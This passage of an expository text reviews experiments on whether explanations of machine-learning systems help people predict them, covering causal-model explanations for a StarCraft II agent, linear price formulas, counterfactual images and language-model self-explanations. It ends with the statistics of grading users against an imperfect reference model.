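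Earlier studies were mostly discouraging too. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it, although another team found some explanations of text classifiers useful.

### Explanations drawn from a causal model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reported better results from an experiment with explanations taken from a causal model. The researchers studied agents that learn by trial and error, including one that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Their action influence model is a structural causal model in which every arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For example, one equation might give the number of supply depots after the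 agent builds a depot. The researchers drew the graph by hand, with nine variables and four actions, and fitted the equations to records of the agent's play.

To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the agent's goals. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it also works out when the agent would have built barracks and reports how those conditions differ from the actual ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot but would have built barracks if it had three. The user reads that the agent built a depot to have more depots, in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

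These equations describe how actions affect the game but not how the agent chooses among them. Madumal and colleagues therefore added a rule predicting that the agent takes the action whose variable is furthest from the value the equations predict. With linear equations, the rule was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, so an examiner could grade users' answers against the model only in StarCraft II.

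The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. They watched five clips of the game, and those with explanations could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for answering "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
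|---|---|
| From the action influence model | 10.90 |
| From a more detailed version of that model | 10.20 |
| Naming the variables an action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group without explanations scored barely above the 8 points that answering "I don't know" every time would earn. The top group's lead over each of the two lowest groups was statistically significant, but the detailed version's lead was not. The marks depended on what the agent did next, not on the causal model behind the explanations, so participants could not score well just by repeating what they had read.

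Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not clearly show this gain. The top group's average was only 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than that of the group without explanations, and the difference was not significant. No measure of trust differed significantly either. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences. It also tested only whether participants could predict the agent's next action, which they could do from familiarity with the game, without knowing which variable would have changed the agent's choice.

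### When users can see the whole model

If the learner is simple enough, the bank could show people the causal model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). One linear formula predicted New York apartment prices from two features, and another used eight. Some participants saw a formula with its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so only the presentation varied.

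In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula, even though they had an exact causal model of the learner and everything else they needed to calculate the right answer. A complete reference model can therefore be a poor explanation, and the bank should not assume that the model it uses for marking is also the right one to send to applicants.

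The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. But in a third, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference between people who could see the formula and people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's coefficients distracted people from the apartments.

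A person can predict a learner's output well and still not notice that the output is wrong. What-if questions test only prediction. If the bank wants loan officers to overrule bad decisions, it needs a separate test in which some of the learner's decisions are mistakes.

Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people followed the predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points out of 5, than people with the hidden eight-feature formula, but they followed the predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

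### Deciding which features count as relevant

With images, an examiner first has to establish which features the learner uses. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues did this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), using computer-generated pictures of two invented animals that differ in leg position. They trained a network on pictures in which colour and block shape were also related to the type of animal. They then varied one attribute at a time and recorded how the network's output changed.

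They had already checked that the task was hard enough for explanations to make a difference. In a preliminary study, 43 people saw only pictures sorted by the network's output, and 49% identified colour as relevant, while 86% identified the legs. *Two4Two*, an earlier paper on such pictures, reports a similar pilot.

The main study had 240 participants, and the team analysed data from 192 of them. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. A second saw counterfactual pictures, which gradually turn one animal into the other. A third saw "concepts", highlighted regions that the method had picked out automatically. Everyone then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network.

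| Attribute | Outputs that flip when it changes | Correct answer | Right, sorted pictures | Right, counterfactuals | Right, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 3.5% (turning), 3.6% (bending) | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
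| Background | 2.6% | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

Overall, people who saw counterfactual pictures were right 84.5% of the time and people who saw sorted pictures 80.8%, not a significant difference. People who saw concepts were right only 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of them expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own and could not interpret a region that covered the whole animal. Without the group that saw only sorted pictures, 84.5% would have looked like a success for counterfactual explanations.

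The answer key is open to dispute because changing the background flips about one output in 38, so it does affect the network. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because changing it, unlike, say, making the animals redder, doesn't consistently push the output in one direction. That is a sensible rule, but the participants had only the words "relevant" and "irrelevant" to go on. Some of those who saw counterfactual pictures noticed that the background changed slightly and called it relevant, which was correct by Woodward's definition of a cause. An examiner can avoid this ambiguity by asking how often, or in which direction, a change would alter the output.

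The team also removed 48 people whose written answers suggested copying or a serious misunderstanding. Of these, 9 had seen sorted pictures, 18 counterfactuals and 21 concepts. If an explanation confuses people and the examiner drops them, the explanation will look better than it is. An examiner should test whether people understand the task before showing them an explanation, and exclude nobody afterwards.

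### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and readers naturally generalise from them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether these generalisations are right:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation might help to answer.
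3. People infer the first model's answer to each related question, or say that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the related questions to the first model and compare its answers with what people inferred.

Precision is the share of inferences that match, leaving out questions the explanation doesn't settle. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions it does settle, so it is higher when an explanation covers more varied cases. Both measures are needed because an explanation can be precise simply by applying to very few cases.

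For instance, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it is not. Across many factual yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

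An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible human judges found it. The judges' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their figures don't show how much the explanations added. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

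Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but the gain was only about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the altered question included extra facts, and by 1 point or less when a language model had written the question. Some volunteers did better when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Others changed a right answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

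Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have overtaken all three, so neither team's percentages describe explanations from current systems. Two of the older findings still held in 2026: people's impressions of an explanation were a bad guide to what they could predict, and a model's step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer.

### Language models standing in for users

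Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another. For the factual questions, agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 instead of people in a second task, about which of two replies a reader would prefer.

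Hong and Roth's results are much less encouraging. Their language-model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge, 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for the volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the judges' averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The judges could also skip questions, so part of their gain may come from answering more often.

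The two teams gave people different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators had passed an 11-question exam and were told to infer only what the explanation logically implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers could guess on any grounds. A language model seems able to imitate a trained reader who reasons strictly from the text, but applicants reading a bank's letter are not trained readers. A newer model would not necessarily imitate them better, since it might make fewer of the mistakes people make. The bank could use a language model to find badly worded questions before a test, but should not report the model's score as an estimate of what applicants understand.

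### When the answer key contains errors

All of these experiments marked predictions against the learner's own behaviour. An examiner who can't run the learner on every question has to mark some answers against the reference model, which will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the user is right with probability u, and the reference model is right with probability m. If their errors are independent, the examiner marks an answer correct when both are right or both are wrong:

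expected score = u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − m)

For a user who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With a model that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the examiner knows m from checks on the reference model, solving for u gives the correction:

u = (score + m − 1) / (2m − 1)

For the 62% score, this gives (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.80, the correct value. But dividing by 0.40 magnifies the random error in the score, so the examiner needs many more questions to estimate u with the same precision.

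| Accuracy of the reference model | Expected score of a user who is right 80% of the time | Questions needed, compared with a perfect key |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | the same |
| 90% | 74% | about 2 times as many |
| 70% | 62% | about 9 times as many |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Measured differences in accuracy between groups are multiplied by 2m − 1, where m is the causal model's accuracy. If explanations raise users' accuracy by 10 points, the measured gain will be 8 points with a 90% accurate model and 4 points with a 70% accurate one. As long as m is above 50%, independent errors can hide a real benefit, but on average they won't create a false one.

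Errors that the user shares with the reference model are worse, and they are likely whenever the explanation and the answer key come from the same surrogate. If the surrogate is 90% accurate, a user who has fully learned it scores 100%, while a user who understands the learner perfectly scores 90%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

Comparing people who see explanations with people who don't doesn't solve this problem. Suppose both groups are right 90% of the time. The group without explanations makes errors that are independent of the surrogate's, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% against the surrogate. The group with explanations has learned the surrogate, including its errors, and scores 100%. The bank would report an 18-point gain when the true gain is zero.

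The correction formula fails here as well. For a score of 100% and a 90% accurate model, it gives (1 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 1.125, or 112.5%. An impossible result like this is a sign of shared errors, but smaller overlaps don't produce one. If c is the probability that the user and the model are both wrong about the same question, the expected score is u + m − 1 + 2c. With u and m both at 90%, c can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the same level of understanding can produce any score from 80% to 100%.

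If running the learner on every question would take too much work because a person has to rewrite a text each time, the examiner can estimate c by running it on only some of them. Suppose a user gives 200 answers, and 190 of them match the key. The examiner runs the learner on the 10 questions where the user and the key differ, and finds that the user was right about 4. The examiner also runs it on a random 50 of the 190 matching answers and finds that 44, or 88%, were right. The estimate of the user's true accuracy is then (0.88 × 190 + 4) / 200, or about 86%, instead of the 95% that the key alone would give. This takes 60 runs of the learner instead of 200, and the examiner doesn't have to assume anything about whether the errors are independent.
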